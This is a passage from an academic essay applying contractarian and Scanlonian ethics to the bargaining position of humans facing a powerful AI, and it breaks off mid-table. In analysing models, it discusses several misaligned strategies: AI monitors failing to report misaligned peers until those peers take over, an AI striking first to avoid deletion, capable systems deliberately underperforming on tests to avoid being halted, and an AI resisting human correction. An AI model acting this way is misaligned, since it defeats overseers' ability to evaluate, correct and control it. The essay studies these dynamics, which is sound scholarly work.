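In his conclusion, Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do great damage as a side effect of its activities, such as pollution, and that humans could then bribe it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that has no use for anything they own.

### The parts of Mohseni's model

Mohseni makes the AI's need for humans a quantity that can change. The two parties divide one unit of resources, and six numbers describe their situation:

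- *x* is the share of resources that humans get. The AI gets the rest.
- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human support. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it needs nobody.
- *κ* is the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it can achieve with each unit of resources.
- *α* is its alignment, the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to how well humans do. The remaining weight goes to its own goal.
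- *δ* is the cost that a breakdown in bargaining imposes on humans, as a fraction of what they had before AI.
- *γ* is the cost that a breakdown imposes on the AI, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

In the model, human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans hold all the resources and s is 1, so their welfare is 0.632, which Mohseni calls b_H. The AI's inventions then raise s, so humans can be as well off as before with a smaller share. This break-even share, x_h, is 1/s. If s reaches 10, for example, humans need a tenth of the resources.

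Mohseni calls the relationship a mutualism, a term from biology, if both sides do better than they would without each other. For humans, that baseline is 0.632.

### What bargaining guarantees

A party to a bargain will refuse an offer that leaves it worse off than no agreement would, so bargaining guarantees humans only what they would have without an agreement (their disagreement point). The arrival of a powerful AI can lower this point below what humans had before. Humans may then have no such reason to refuse an offer that leaves them worse off than if the AI had never existed.

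Suppose a breakdown would cost humans half of their earlier welfare, so that their disagreement point is 0.316, and that they need 5 per cent of the resources to keep doing the work the AI depends on. With s at 10, that share gives them 0.393. An AI that bargains hard enough will offer exactly that share, and people will accept because the alternative is worse. The agreement is peaceful, wastes no resources, and is better for both sides than a breakdown, but it leaves people much worse off than they were before AI.

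Gauthier's Lockean proviso is meant to exclude this kind of disadvantage from the bargain. Mohseni leaves the disadvantage in because he wants to know what the parties would do, and he doesn't assume that either will respect the proviso. If bargaining broke down, an AI could worsen people's fallback position without going to war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

To see how much bargaining power matters, Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In 62 per cent of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would be apart, even though the AI cared nothing for humans. The bargain produced such a division in only 37 per cent. Mohseni warns that these percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities, but the gap between them shows how often the parties can fail to reach a mutually beneficial deal when one exists.

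### Why exchange fails when the AI can manage alone

An AI with no concern for people gives them resources only to keep its own output up. If it goes it alone with everything, it produces κθ. If it leaves humans a share x that is large enough to sustain their work, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from dealing with them only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it will give them is 1 − θ. Humans need more than x_h to come out ahead. Both sides can therefore gain only if

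θ < 1 − x_h

If sustaining human labour and institutions takes a larger share than x_h, that larger share replaces x_h. With x_h at 0.1 and θ at 0.8, any division that gives humans between 10 and 20 per cent benefits both sides. When θ reaches 0.9, no division benefits both. At 0.95, the AI would give up at most 5 per cent, and humans would need 10.

The AI's capability does not affect whether this condition holds, because it multiplies what the AI produces with human help and what it produces alone by the same factor. Gauthier's bargain had the same feature. An AI could be a good partner only while it still depended on people, however capable it was.

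Humans might also get a share by being dangerous. If they can do damage of γ when cooperation breaks down, the AI will give up to 1 − θ + γ to avoid a breakdown. An AI that needs nobody would still leave humans more than a tenth of the resources if they could destroy 15 per cent of its output. But the same damage is a weaker threat as the AI becomes more capable. A group that can destroy 15 units threatens 15 per cent of what an AI with a capability of 100 can produce, but only 1.5 per cent when its capability reaches 1,000. Even while the threat works, the AI gets only peace in return for what it gives humans, and it would be better off if they didn't exist.

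Mohseni's result also limits the protection that Thompson expects humans to get from competition among AIs. Several AIs competing for human partners would bid the human share up to what human help is worth to them, which is again 1 − θ, but they would bid no higher, and their competition can't keep that value from falling.

Competition among humans makes their position worse, because groups that can each supply what the AI needs will undercut one another until the price falls to what a group would get with no deal. Only a group that the AI can't replace, such as one that controls the supply of chips, keeps its leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays above its old standard of living without any concern from the AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 to stay above theirs when θ is only 0.5. The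 contrast arises because Mohseni assumes, plausibly but without deriving it, that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. A contractarian may therefore have to assess the standing of data-centre owners with an AI separately from everyone else's.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson and others reply that an AI could benefit from buying human work even if it did every job better. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trade depends on what each party gives up to do a task. Suppose that with an hour of computing, an AI can produce either 100 engineering designs or 20 kilograms of zinc, so it gives up five designs for each kilogram. In an hour, a person can produce either one kilogram of zinc or a tenth of a design. The AI is far better at both, but both sides gain if it buys her zinc for anything between a tenth of a design and five designs per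 kilogram. Because the AI's own time is so productive, it could give her up to fifty times as many designs for an hour's work as she could produce herself.

The example assumes the person is already there, but her food, house and power use land and energy that could supply computers instead. If the resources that support her for an hour would let the AI produce ten more designs, it gains ten designs by taking them and loses five by having to make the zinc itself. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who has defended the argument from comparative advantage, makes an exception for this case. If people can turn energy into computing, starving humans to make more AI might be worthwhile.

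Comparative advantage thus ensures that human work has some value to the AI, or in Mohseni's terms that θ is below 1, but that value may not cover what people need to live as well as before, which would require 1 − θ to be greater than x_h. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

### How much the AI would have to care

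Once θ reaches 1 and humans can't threaten the AI, they can stay above their old standard of living only if it cares about them. Mohseni calculates how much. By leaving humans their break-even share, the AI gives up κx_h of its own output, to which it gives a weight of 1 − α. In return, humans get b_H, to which it gives a weight of α. The AI has to consider this worthwhile, so the smallest sufficient alignment, α*, satisfies

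α* ≥ κx_h/(κx_h + b_H)

This holds however the two sides bargain, because it requires only that both do better than they would apart. The table shows the bound with b_H at 0.632. In the middle column, humans always need a tenth of the resources. In the last column, the productivity of resources in human hands grows as fast as the AI's capability, so the share that humans need falls from a tenth to a hundredth and then to a thousandth.

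| Capability κ | Lowest possible α* if x_h stays at 0.1 | Lowest possible α* if human productivity keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

In the middle column, the AI must weigh human welfare about 1.6 times as heavily as its own goal in the first row, 16 times in the second and 158 times in the third. An AI with all the bargaining power would need to care about human welfare somewhat more than the bound requires, with an α of 0.73 in the first row and 0.96 in the second. The last column stays flat because κx_h stays at 1. The AI could do more with each unit of land or energy, but people would need proportionally fewer units.

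The numbers depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's output, so 0.61 is not a target for engineers. The upward trend in the middle column holds whatever the units, but it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, that the AI's use for an extra unit of resources grows without limit compared with what that unit is worth to humans. He allows that this could be false. An AI with a goal it can complete would have less and less use for extra resources. Technology could also keep reducing what people need, though Mohseni doubts that it could do so indefinitely for food, land and energy.

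Mohseni's main results use a bargaining rule from the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The results change little when he instead uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the two-party form of Gauthier's minimax relative concession. For AIs with θ above 0.8, the typical α* was 0.97 under Nash's rule and 0.96 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

An AI also has to keep caring about humans as its developers copy and modify it. Suppose aligned versions leave humans a tenth of their resources, while a misaligned version keeps everything and so grows faster. The misaligned version will spread unless penalties take at least a tenth of its resources on average. If monitors catch 30 per cent of misaligned systems and confiscate half of each one's resources, the average loss is 15 per cent, which is enough. But if AI systems do the monitoring and the misaligned ones report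 nobody, enforcement weakens as they multiply. Once they make up more than a third of the population, the average loss falls below a tenth and they take over.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

Law might keep trade going where goodwill is lacking. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that current law pushes humans and advanced AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is the property of a company, which may delete or retrain it at any time. An AI with goals of its own can foresee this and has reason to attack first, which gives humans reason to attack before it does. The paper illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

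Threatening the AI with punishment hardly helps, since it already expects humans to shut it down. A right against deletion might help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI with that right gets a payoff of 1,500 by working obediently for humans and 1,000 by fighting them, so it obeys. But if it expected 1,600 from a fight, it would rebel. Humans would also struggle to make a credible promise to keep respecting the right as AI systems became more capable.

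Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. A contract could not secure peace directly, because a serious enough breach would leave nobody able to sue. But courts could enforce smaller deals, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer cure, and after enough of these each side would have more to gain from keeping the other around. With the payoffs above, peace would be worth more to an AI than a surprise attack only if it expected to gain more than 2,000 from future trade. Owning property would also give the AI something to lose, so the law could deter it with fines.

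They restrict the argument to AI systems of moderate power. They concede that more powerful systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking them. They add that comparative advantage might keep even a superintelligence out of that category for a long time. Mohseni accepts that rights can support trade while trade is valuable, but in his model its value falls to zero as θ approaches 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the AI's expected gains from trade would drop below 2,000, and a surprise attack would become its better choice again. A law that still protected people at that point would need an enforcer. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on whether that AI cared about them. A constraint built into the first AI could also enforce the law, but that would be a form of alignment.

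### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

Two sides that both gain from trade may still fight if one is growing stronger. The rising power can't convincingly promise to keep today's terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones, so the declining power may prefer to fight while it still can. Political scientists such as James Fearon and Robert Powell have studied this commitment problem as a cause of war.

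Suppose humans get a payoff of 0.5 under their current agreement with an AI and could keep it by halting AI development. If development continues, the AI will be able to give them 0.8 and still be better off than if they had halted development. But everyone knows that by then it will need to offer them only 0.3. Humans therefore halt development, and both sides lose what they could have gained. A promise of 0.8 would prevent this loss if humans could rely on it.

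Mohseni finds that giving an AI some concern for humans can make the problem worse. In an example where the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, he varies how independent it becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. When the AI has no concern for humans, 65 per cent of these cases end in a halt that hurts both sides. When α, its level of concern, is 0.8, the figure rises to 86 per cent. The more caring AI gives humans everything in the first period, while it is still weak, so they have more to lose by letting it grow. The problem shrinks only when α is very high, and disappears at 0.998.

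Mohseni recommends building devices that commit AI systems to future terms while humans can still call a halt. In effect, he wants people to negotiate as much as possible while AI systems still have reason to bargain with them. A device designed later would have to bind an AI that might find a way around it, and the AI would have more power over the terms.

To use their power to halt development well, humans also need to know how capable the AI is. If they plan to stop any highly capable system, such a system has reason to do badly on their tests. Mohseni shows that highly capable systems, whether aligned or misaligned, will hide their ability if they lose little by doing so and such systems aren't too common. An aligned AI has reason to hide its ability because it may also value being able to continue. The tests then reveal very little, and catching an AI hiding its ability doesn't show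 that it is misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

### Would an independent AI bother to harm anyone?

People might also become safer as they become less useful. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) defends legal rights for AI systems on grounds similar to Salib and Goldstein's. In the discussion that followed, Barnett argued that as people lose influence, AI systems can harm them more easily but have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans in a modern economy, so almost nobody has reason to attack them. If they controlled the world's major governments, their opponents might have a reason.

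Barnett recognises that people often harm wild animals they don't see as a threat, by clearing land. He doubts that AI systems would treat humans this way because people, unlike animals, can negotiate and keep agreements, and might enhance their abilities or upload their minds to computers to keep up. He also makes a version of the insurance argument, based on the possibility that each AI might one day be the weaker party itself.

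A critic in the same discussion replies that the ability to negotiate can be worth very little. AI systems that cared nothing for people could agree among themselves to take what humans own, then offer terms to avoid a fight. As humans weakened, the terms would get worse, until the offer was a painless death for those who didn't resist, which both sides would still prefer to a war.

Barnett answers that such extortion probably wouldn't leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He admits that he hasn't fully defended this claim. Mohseni's distinction also puts it in doubt, because total wealth doesn't determine how much the weaker side receives. The world may become far richer even as people's welfare falls from 0.632 to 0.393.

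Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, the end of mutualism does them no harm and they keep what they had. The dispute is therefore largely about whether an independent AI would want the land, energy and materials that people use. Farmers and ranchers have taken a great deal of land from hunter-gatherers who posed no threat to them, so the hunter-gatherer precedent is not reassuring.

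People may also want to keep the power to correct an AI, not just to be materially comfortable. Even an AI with modest goals has some reason to resist this, because correction could stop it from achieving them. Suppose control makes up a fifth of what people care about, they would use it to correct the AI half the time, and the AI's goal is otherwise fully achieved. In Mohseni's model, an AI with all the bargaining power then needs an α of at least 0.71 to accept their control. If they would correct it 90 per cent of the time, it needs 0.82. The more effective human oversight is, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it.

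### From advantage to obligation

A contractarian can use these models to find out where an agreement would benefit both sides. In Thompson's taxation case, humans have no such agreement with the AI. It takes part of their output every year and gives nothing back, so it betters itself by making them worse off, which the Lockean proviso forbids. The AI's restraint serves its own interest, but the humans have no reason to accept the arrangement except that they can't escape. Thompson's paper therefore gives more reason to expect that humans would survive than that the AI would have reason to treat them justly. Of his four cases, only trade backed by sanctions and trade on credit resemble a contract that both sides have reason to make.

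Mohseni's example of humans who settle for 0.393 divides contractarians. A Hobbesian can treat the deal as binding, since Hobbes held that agreements made out of fear are valid in the state of nature. Gauthier would count it as acquiescence, because it starts from a position that the AI's power has made worse. Mohseni doesn't take sides. He uses welfare before AI as his standard because people who hope for a lasting partnership expect to do better than that, but he says he isn't claiming it is the right standard.

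A model of advantage also cannot settle whether obligations depend on advantage. In Mohseni's model, an AI leaves resources to humans because it needs them, fears them or cares about them. An AI that did so because it believed it owed them something would look the same as one with a higher α. When θ reaches 1 and γ falls to zero, the model implies that an indifferent AI has no reason to give people anything. A contractarian will infer that people no longer have a claim on the AI, while a critic such as Buchanan or Nussbaum will say that they have lost only the means of enforcing their claim.

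## What Scanlon's test requires of a very powerful agent

Buchanan and Nussbaum believe that people keep their claims after losing the power to enforce them. If they are right, something other than power must determine what those claims are. Scanlon identifies them by asking which principles no one could reasonably reject, a test he sets out in full in *What We Owe to Each Other*. Applying the test to a powerful AI assumes that the AI must justify itself to humans, and leaves open why it would care about doing so.

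### How the test works

Suikkanen's *Contractualism* (2020) reconstructs the test as a comparison of principles, beginning with a proposed one. Scanlon's principles are more flexible than commands such as "never lie". They describe which considerations are good enough reasons for acting in a certain way, and they allow exceptions. There are always at least two candidates, one that permits the act and one that forbids it.

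The next step is to imagine that people generally accept each principle and to identify the positions this would put them in. Suppose AI systems may cut off a household's electricity for one minute whenever they have a better use for the power. A single interruption is trivial, but a household that suffers 720 of them a day has no power half the time, a burden that anyone judging the interruptions one by one would miss.

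Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, adds that people want assurance about what others will do. He uses Mill's word for this, "security", and treats it as a reason separate from the effects of any particular act. If a principle lets others take a family's house, the family can't plan its life around the house, even if nobody ever takes it.

Each position then gives its occupants reasons for or against the principle. Scanlon counts only generic reasons, which anyone in that position would have, whatever their tastes. These include reasons to avoid bodily injury, to be able to rely on other people's word, and to have control over one's own body. A farmer has a generic reason to object to an AI's solar panels if they shade his crops, but not if he just dislikes their colour.

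Under Scanlon's test, a person must object on their own behalf. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) builds the test's restrictions on objections into a formal model for artificial agents, in which every objection belongs to one individual and appeals to something that would matter to anyone in a similar position.

Objections to a principle can concern more than welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. Those who lose out suffer equally under both, but the racist principle also fails to respect them as persons. Humans could make a similar complaint if an AI rationed electricity by species instead of by lottery.

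The last step is to compare the strongest objection that any individual has to each principle. Someone can reasonably reject a principle if her objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to an available alternative. In the electricity case, the household loses half of every day's power if AI systems may interrupt the supply, while each system occasionally waits a minute if interruptions are forbidden. The household can therefore reasonably reject the principle that permits the interruptions.

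### Why threats carry no weight

How long each party could hold out without an agreement doesn't affect this comparison. Suppose an AI has the only cure for an epidemic and demands all of a town's farmland in return. The townspeople will agree, because otherwise they will die. But they could reasonably reject a principle that lets the owner of a life-saving cure charge whatever desperate people will pay. Under that principle they would lose their livelihoods, while under a price limit the AI would lose only some of its profit.

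Even if the AI's threat to walk away is sincere, it gives the townspeople a prudent reason to sign but isn't a burden that the price limit would impose on the AI. If making the cure used up energy that the AI needed to keep running, however, that burden would count in its favour.

Scanlon now regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on facts about what reasons people have. He calls his form of justification *interactive*, meaning that whether one person's reason is good enough to reject a principle depends on the reasons of everyone else whom the principle affects. Gauthier's theory and that of the political philosopher Gerald Gaus are not interactive. In both, other people's reasons matter to someone only if he happens to care about them or if what they do affects him, so a single person who cares nothing for the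 needy can block a duty to help them. An indifferent AI could do the same under Gauthier's theory, but under Scanlon's its indifference would not be a reason to reject any principle.

People seem to judge the stronger party more leniently. *Bargaining power, outside options, and moral judgment* (Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,616 participants, using everyday situations in which one of two people could do something unpleasant that would benefit both. Participants thought it less appropriate for the person with the worse fallback to refuse the task or ask the other to do it. Their judgements seemed to depend on which person had the better fallback, not on how much better it was. If people carried this habit over to AI systems, they might excuse conduct in a powerful system that they would condemn in a weak one.

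Scanlon's test depends on what people could reasonably reject, not on what they actually accept, so humans' acceptance of a powerful agent's conduct would not show that the conduct was justified. As Suikkanen explains, some people are so modest that they don't object even to being mistreated. If actual acceptance were enough, it would be right to mistreat them. Scanlon's test protects them because they could reasonably reject such treatment, even though they don't. It would also protect people who had come to think that a superior machine was entitled to whatever it wanted.

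### Land and energy

Suppose an AI wants the land on which a region's people live and the energy they use. Three principles might govern what it may do:

- **Better use:** an agent may take whatever it can use more productively than the present holders.
- **Security:** an agent may take what others live on only if it leaves them secure and gives them a say in the terms.
- **No taking:** an agent may take nothing that others live on.

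| Principle | Humans' strongest objection | The AI's strongest objection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use | They lose their homes, food and power | It might lose its own resources to a more productive agent | Humans can reject it |
| Security | Some of them must move or change how they live | It gets less, and must negotiate | Nobody can reject it |
| No taking | Little or none | It can't use even what people could easily spare | The AI can reject it |

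Humans have about as strong an objection to the better-use principle as anyone could have. The alternative, the security principle, keeps the AI from doing some of what it hoped to do. If the AI needed the energy to survive, its objection to the security principle would be much more serious, and it might have a claim to enough energy to keep running, though it still wouldn't have a claim to all of it.

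The AI's own case for the better-use principle is also weaker than it looks. Derek Parfit argued that Scanlon's test would require a man called Grey to give up an organ and lose a few years of his life, because another man, White, would gain many more years from it. Scanlon replies that if organs had to go to whoever would benefit most, White couldn't count on keeping Grey's. Likewise, an AI that took land under the better-use principle could keep it only until a more productive system wanted it. An AI certain of staying ahead could ignore that risk, but the humans' objection would still be enough to defeat the principle. By contrast, the contractarian argument from insurance protects humans only if the AI fears a successor.

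The no-taking principle fails if the AI has interests. In Mohseni's model, technology can make resources so productive that people live as well as before on a tenth of them. Reserving everything for humans would then deny the AI a great deal to spare people a small loss. People might reasonably object to leaving particular homes or to not being consulted, but the security principle already accounts for those objections. If the AI has no interests, the no-taking principle can't burden it, and only people who could benefit from what the AI would do with the resources would have objections to the principle.

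An AI that gave people only material security would not pass Scanlon's test, since it could do that by keeping them on a comfortable reserve. Scanlon thinks people also have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. This gives them a say without letting any one of them veto a decision. In one of his examples, officials must remove hazardous waste from a city. Some of it will escape into the air during the work, but leaving it in place would be worse, and they can't evacuate everybody. If they take precautions and warn people to stay indoors, no resident can reasonably reject a principle that lets them proceed. Similarly, an AI might be justified in clearing contaminated land even if one resident objected.

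A contractualist has to justify property rules too, so humans can't win the argument merely by pointing out that they own the land. But they can appeal to Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices, which says that when people need some shared practice to prevent a serious harm, and the existing one is neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome, it is wrong to violate it. Existing property law might meet these conditions in some respects and not in others. Where a needed practice doesn't exist yet, Scanlon holds that people have to help establish it, and that behaving well on their own is not enough. An AI that privately decided how much land to leave for humans would not meet this requirement, even if the amount was generous.

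The result also protects humans more than Gauthier's proviso does, which allowed an AI to drive humans off fertile land if doing so only made the AI as well off as it would have been in their absence. On Scanlon's test, the humans' objection does not depend on how the AI would have fared without them.

### Rescue

The security principle concerns what the AI may take. Scanlon also derives a duty to help, which he calls the Rescue Principle. If someone can prevent something very bad from happening to another person by making "a slight or even moderate sacrifice", it is wrong not to. The principle is the same for everyone, but a more capable agent can do more before its sacrifice stops being moderate. A person might not have to secure a village's water supply if it would take years of her life, but an AI that could do it with an hour of computing would have to.

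Small sacrifices add up. Suppose each rescue uses one millionth of an AI's yearly output. Ten thousand rescues a year would use 1 per cent, but half a million would use half, which is more than a moderate sacrifice. If the AI then became a thousand times more productive and each rescue took the same resources as before, half a million rescues would use only 0.05 per cent of its output, and it could no longer refuse them on the ground that the sacrifice was too great.

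Some contractualists think the duty goes much further. Ashford (2003) argues in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* that, as the world now stands, contractualist duties to help people in need are about as demanding as utilitarian ones. She proposes a stricter principle that requires even great sacrifices to prevent something very bad. A person who will die in agony without help seems to have a stronger objection to being left without it than a rich person has to giving away most of her income.

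Scanlon replies that people have to consider what it would be like to live under a principle, and each of them might need help as well as have to give it. Everyone therefore has some reason to want help and some reason to want freedom from constant demands. This reply fits an AI badly if the AI will almost always be the helper, because it then can't weigh the burden of giving help against the benefit of receiving it. Any limit on its duty has to come from comparing its reasons for wanting room for its own projects directly with other people's reasons for wanting to be rescued. The AI's reasons are weak as long as rescues demand little of it.

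In *Utilitarianism and Contractualism*, Carruthers favours a version of contractualism that asks each person to do only their fair share to relieve suffering. This would limit a typical person's duties, but if shares depended on ability, an AI with most of the world's productive capacity would have to provide most of the relief.

The AI could reduce the work by preventing emergencies. Scanlon discusses someone who often has to rescue unsupervised children from a pond near her home. She still has to pull them out, but the burden gives her a reason to want a fence or a lifeguard, and to expect others to help arrange one. An AI could similarly ask humans to cooperate with measures that make rescues less frequent.

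### Objecting to being managed

Protection can go too far. An AI with enough knowledge could prevent many injuries by choosing people's jobs, monitoring their conversations and banning dangerous sports. The Rescue Principle seems to support each of these measures, because each might prevent something very bad with almost no sacrifice by the AI.

Humans can object that they would lose control of their lives. Scanlon's account of privacy strengthens this objection. People want others to stay out of their private lives, and they also want justified confidence that others will. An AI that could enter any home at will would deny everyone that confidence, even if it entered one only once in ten years.

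Scanlon also separates choosing for oneself from setting a rule for everyone. One person might reasonably give up some freedom in exchange for protection, while another might reasonably keep the freedom and take the risk. Imposing either choice on everyone then takes away an option that somebody had good reason to prefer. This supports offering close supervision to those who want it and letting others refuse. The objection to imposing a choice is weaker when one person's freedom endangers others, who also have reasons to want protection.

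In a variation on the hazardous-waste case, giving people this freedom leads to more injuries. If officials warn the public, ten people will ignore the warnings and injure their lungs. If the officials work in secret, five people will be injured without having had any chance to avoid it. Even so, the warnings would let everyone protect themselves. Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry doubt that the opportunity to choose is worth anything to a person whose curiosity leads her to the waste.

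Contractualists can answer that residents in general benefit from having the choice, and officials don't know in advance who will misuse it. An AI might know, and could then warn everyone and put a second barrier in front of the one person it expected to climb over the first. She might welcome this or resent being singled out by a machine that had predicted her behaviour. Scanlon's test identifies her reasons for and against the second barrier but doesn't give an obvious answer.

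### A million copies

An AI can add parties to the comparison by copying itself, which no human can do. Suppose a damaged power station can supply either a town of 1,000 people, who will die without power, or a data centre running 10,000 copies of an AI, which will be permanently shut down without it. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that permanent shutdown is as bad for a copy as death is for a person. If each copy has its own objection, the test may favour supplying the data centre.

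In the 1998 book, Scanlon compared individuals' objections one by one and did not allow them to be pooled, so many small complaints could never outweigh one serious one. This rule is harder to apply when the complaints are equal. If a lifeguard can reach either one swimmer or five before the tide drowns them, each of the five has the same objection to being left as the lone swimmer has. Scanlon argued that the lifeguard must still save the five, because otherwise the extra people could complain that their presence made no difference to what she did. Michael Otsuka pointed out that this complaint doesn't give any one of the five a stronger personal reason than the lone swimmer's.

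Scanlon now calls the one-by-one comparison a mistake. He thinks the lone swimmer must consider all five opposing reasons when deciding whether she can reject a principle that favours the larger group. One of them counterbalances hers and the other four remain, so her rejection would be unreasonable. If one of the five objects to a principle that would let the lifeguard save the lone swimmer, another member's reason counterbalances hers, and the objector's own reason is then sufficient to reject the principle. Several people's reasons can therefore count together against rejecting a principle, although a reason for rejecting it must still belong to a single person.

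Unlike the old argument, the new one extends to cases with more than one individual on each side, and at the power station it favours the 10,000 copies. The humans' best reply is to question whether there are 10,000 equal objections. If the copies share the same memories and goals, and a backup could restore them all, shutting one down might do it very little harm. Copies that had diverged over years apart would have a better claim to be separate individuals.

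Humans could also object to a principle that lets an agent increase its claims by copying itself. Nobody's share would be secure, because someone could always create more claimants. The copies could object for the same reason, since later copies could displace them. A better principle would require an agent to provide for its copies from its own resources. If it failed to do so, others might have to help the copies as they would help anyone in danger, since the copies didn't choose to be created. But the creator couldn't use the copies' needs to justify taking the town's electricity if it could supply them another way.

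Smaller interests raise a different problem. Suppose a million copies would each run slightly faster if the AI demolished one family's house. Under the 1998 rule, the family's objection would prevail because it is much stronger than any single copy's. Under the new view, the copies' minor reasons might together count against the family's rejection of a principle that allowed the demolition.

Scanlon's best-known example has the same structure. Falling equipment has pinned Jones in a television station's transmitter room, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks it would be wrong to make Jones wait until the match ends. He used to explain this by saying that the viewers' enjoyment should not be added up. He now argues that their enjoyment is irrelevant to this decision, although it would be relevant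 to deciding when to shut down the transmitter for routine maintenance. By the same reasoning, the copies' speed might matter to when a data centre is repaired but not to whether a family keeps its home.

This makes the protection of humans depend on a judgement about which reasons are relevant. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of what makes a reason relevant, and he describes the question as broadly a moral one. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubts that even the Jones example appeals to commonly held convictions.

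The old rule was safer for the family, but it had unacceptable results in other cases. If one person faced a hundred years of agony and a million others each faced one day less, it favoured the one. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues keep that rule in their model, where the number of reasons makes no difference. The number of copies would therefore not sway an artificial agent built this way, but the agent would need another rule to explain why a lifeguard should save five people instead of one.

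### When one party's projects are vastly larger

Even a single AI might claim that its plans, such as settling the galaxy or answering every question in mathematics, matter more than anything humans do. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) explains that Scanlon doesn't allow direct appeals to impersonal values, such as natural beauty or cultural goods, in working out what people owe one another. This rules out part of the AI's claim. It can't reject the security principle on the grounds that the universe would contain less knowledge. It can object only to what the principle would do to someone, including itself.

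The AI has a personal reason to pursue its projects, but this reason doesn't grow in proportion to their size. Suppose humans have 100 units of resources and need 50 to live securely, while the AI has 1,000 and wants another 100 for its galactic plans. Taking all 100 would leave the humans with nothing, while taking none would leave the AI with 1,000 units for its plans instead of 1,100. The AI's loss would be twice the amount the humans need to live securely, but much less serious.

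In Gauthier's bargain, an agent with limitless wants does better than one that is easily satisfied. Scanlon's generic reasons remove that advantage, since wanting more of something doesn't make losing it a greater burden. Scanlon is also inclined to agree with Parfit that how badly off a person would be can affect the strength of her reason for wanting help.

If the AI's projects would benefit other people, those people's reasons count too. Patients who would die without a medicine that the AI could develop have a serious objection to any principle that prevents the AI from developing it. The AI might then be allowed to take more from the humans nearby, but only because of what the patients would lose. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, explains that welfare enters Scanlon's theory through individuals who could reject a principle that gave their well-being no weight.

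Scanlon's test protects humans less well when the AI's existence might be at stake. The AI's life might be so long and rich that losing it would be a greater loss than a human death. Scanlon requires equal treatment of similar reasons, so he can't exclude this possibility simply because the AI isn't human. If there were only enough power to save either the AI or one person, the AI might have the stronger claim. Humans could object that a principle ranking lives by their richness would leave everyone except the being with the richest life insecure. This objection is serious, but it may not always succeed. Humans have a much stronger case when the AI would survive either way and only wants to expand.

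### Whether "reasonable" assumes the answer

All of these verdicts depend on what it is reasonable to reject, and critics suspect that judging a rejection reasonable already presupposes the moral conclusion. If people can reject the better-use principle because taking their homes is wrong, the test doesn't explain why it is wrong. If they can't give that reason, it may seem unclear why an AI's refusal to compromise is unreasonable.

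Scanlon doesn't allow anyone to reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, since the test is supposed to explain wrongness. People can object only to effects on their lives, such as losing a home, and to the way a principle treats them. Scanlon compares his use of "reasonable" to the way we use the word when judging beliefs. It is unreasonable to reject what the evidence clearly supports, and saying so isn't a moral criticism. A person is reasonable, in this sense, if she does what she has sufficient reason to do, given the considerations that count in that context.

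In Scanlon's theory, whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on everyone's personal reasons, with similar reasons given equal importance. He accepts that this equal treatment is a moral condition, but he thinks it would make the theory circular only if he defended it by claiming that people have a right to it. He defends it by saying that living with others on these terms is appealing. Someone who objects to a principle can be told that it takes her reasons as seriously as anyone else's.

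This answers the charge that the test simply repeats its conclusion. The better-use principle fails because of what it would do to people's lives, and one can see this without first deciding that the principle is wrong. The claim that similar reasons matter equally is harder to defend to an AI that cares only about its own goals. Such an AI could follow every step of the argument and still find nothing appealing in that idea.

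The reply is also less convincing when the verdict depends on relevance, as it does for the million copies. If dismissing their small gains takes a moral judgement, that part of the test's answer does not come from non-moral facts about reasons. Scanlon concedes that this weakens the theory's power to explain. He also concedes that a moral fact can be clearer than the comparison of reasons meant to explain it. For instance, it seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but less obvious how to weigh secure possession of one's own organs against being able to demand other people's.

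### Opposite effects of power

As an AI becomes more powerful, what the two theories require of it changes in opposite directions. Suppose, as before, that humans make 10 units alone and that they and the AI can make 100 together. In the last row below, the AI makes 1,000 alone and humans add nothing to its output. Suppose too that giving up 5 per cent of its output counts as a moderate sacrifice. Scanlon gives no such figure, and this one only shows the direction of change.

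| AI's output alone | What humans gain from Gauthier's bargain | Most aid the AI could owe under the Rescue Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 3 |
| 80 | 5 | 4 |
| 90 | 0 | 4.5 |
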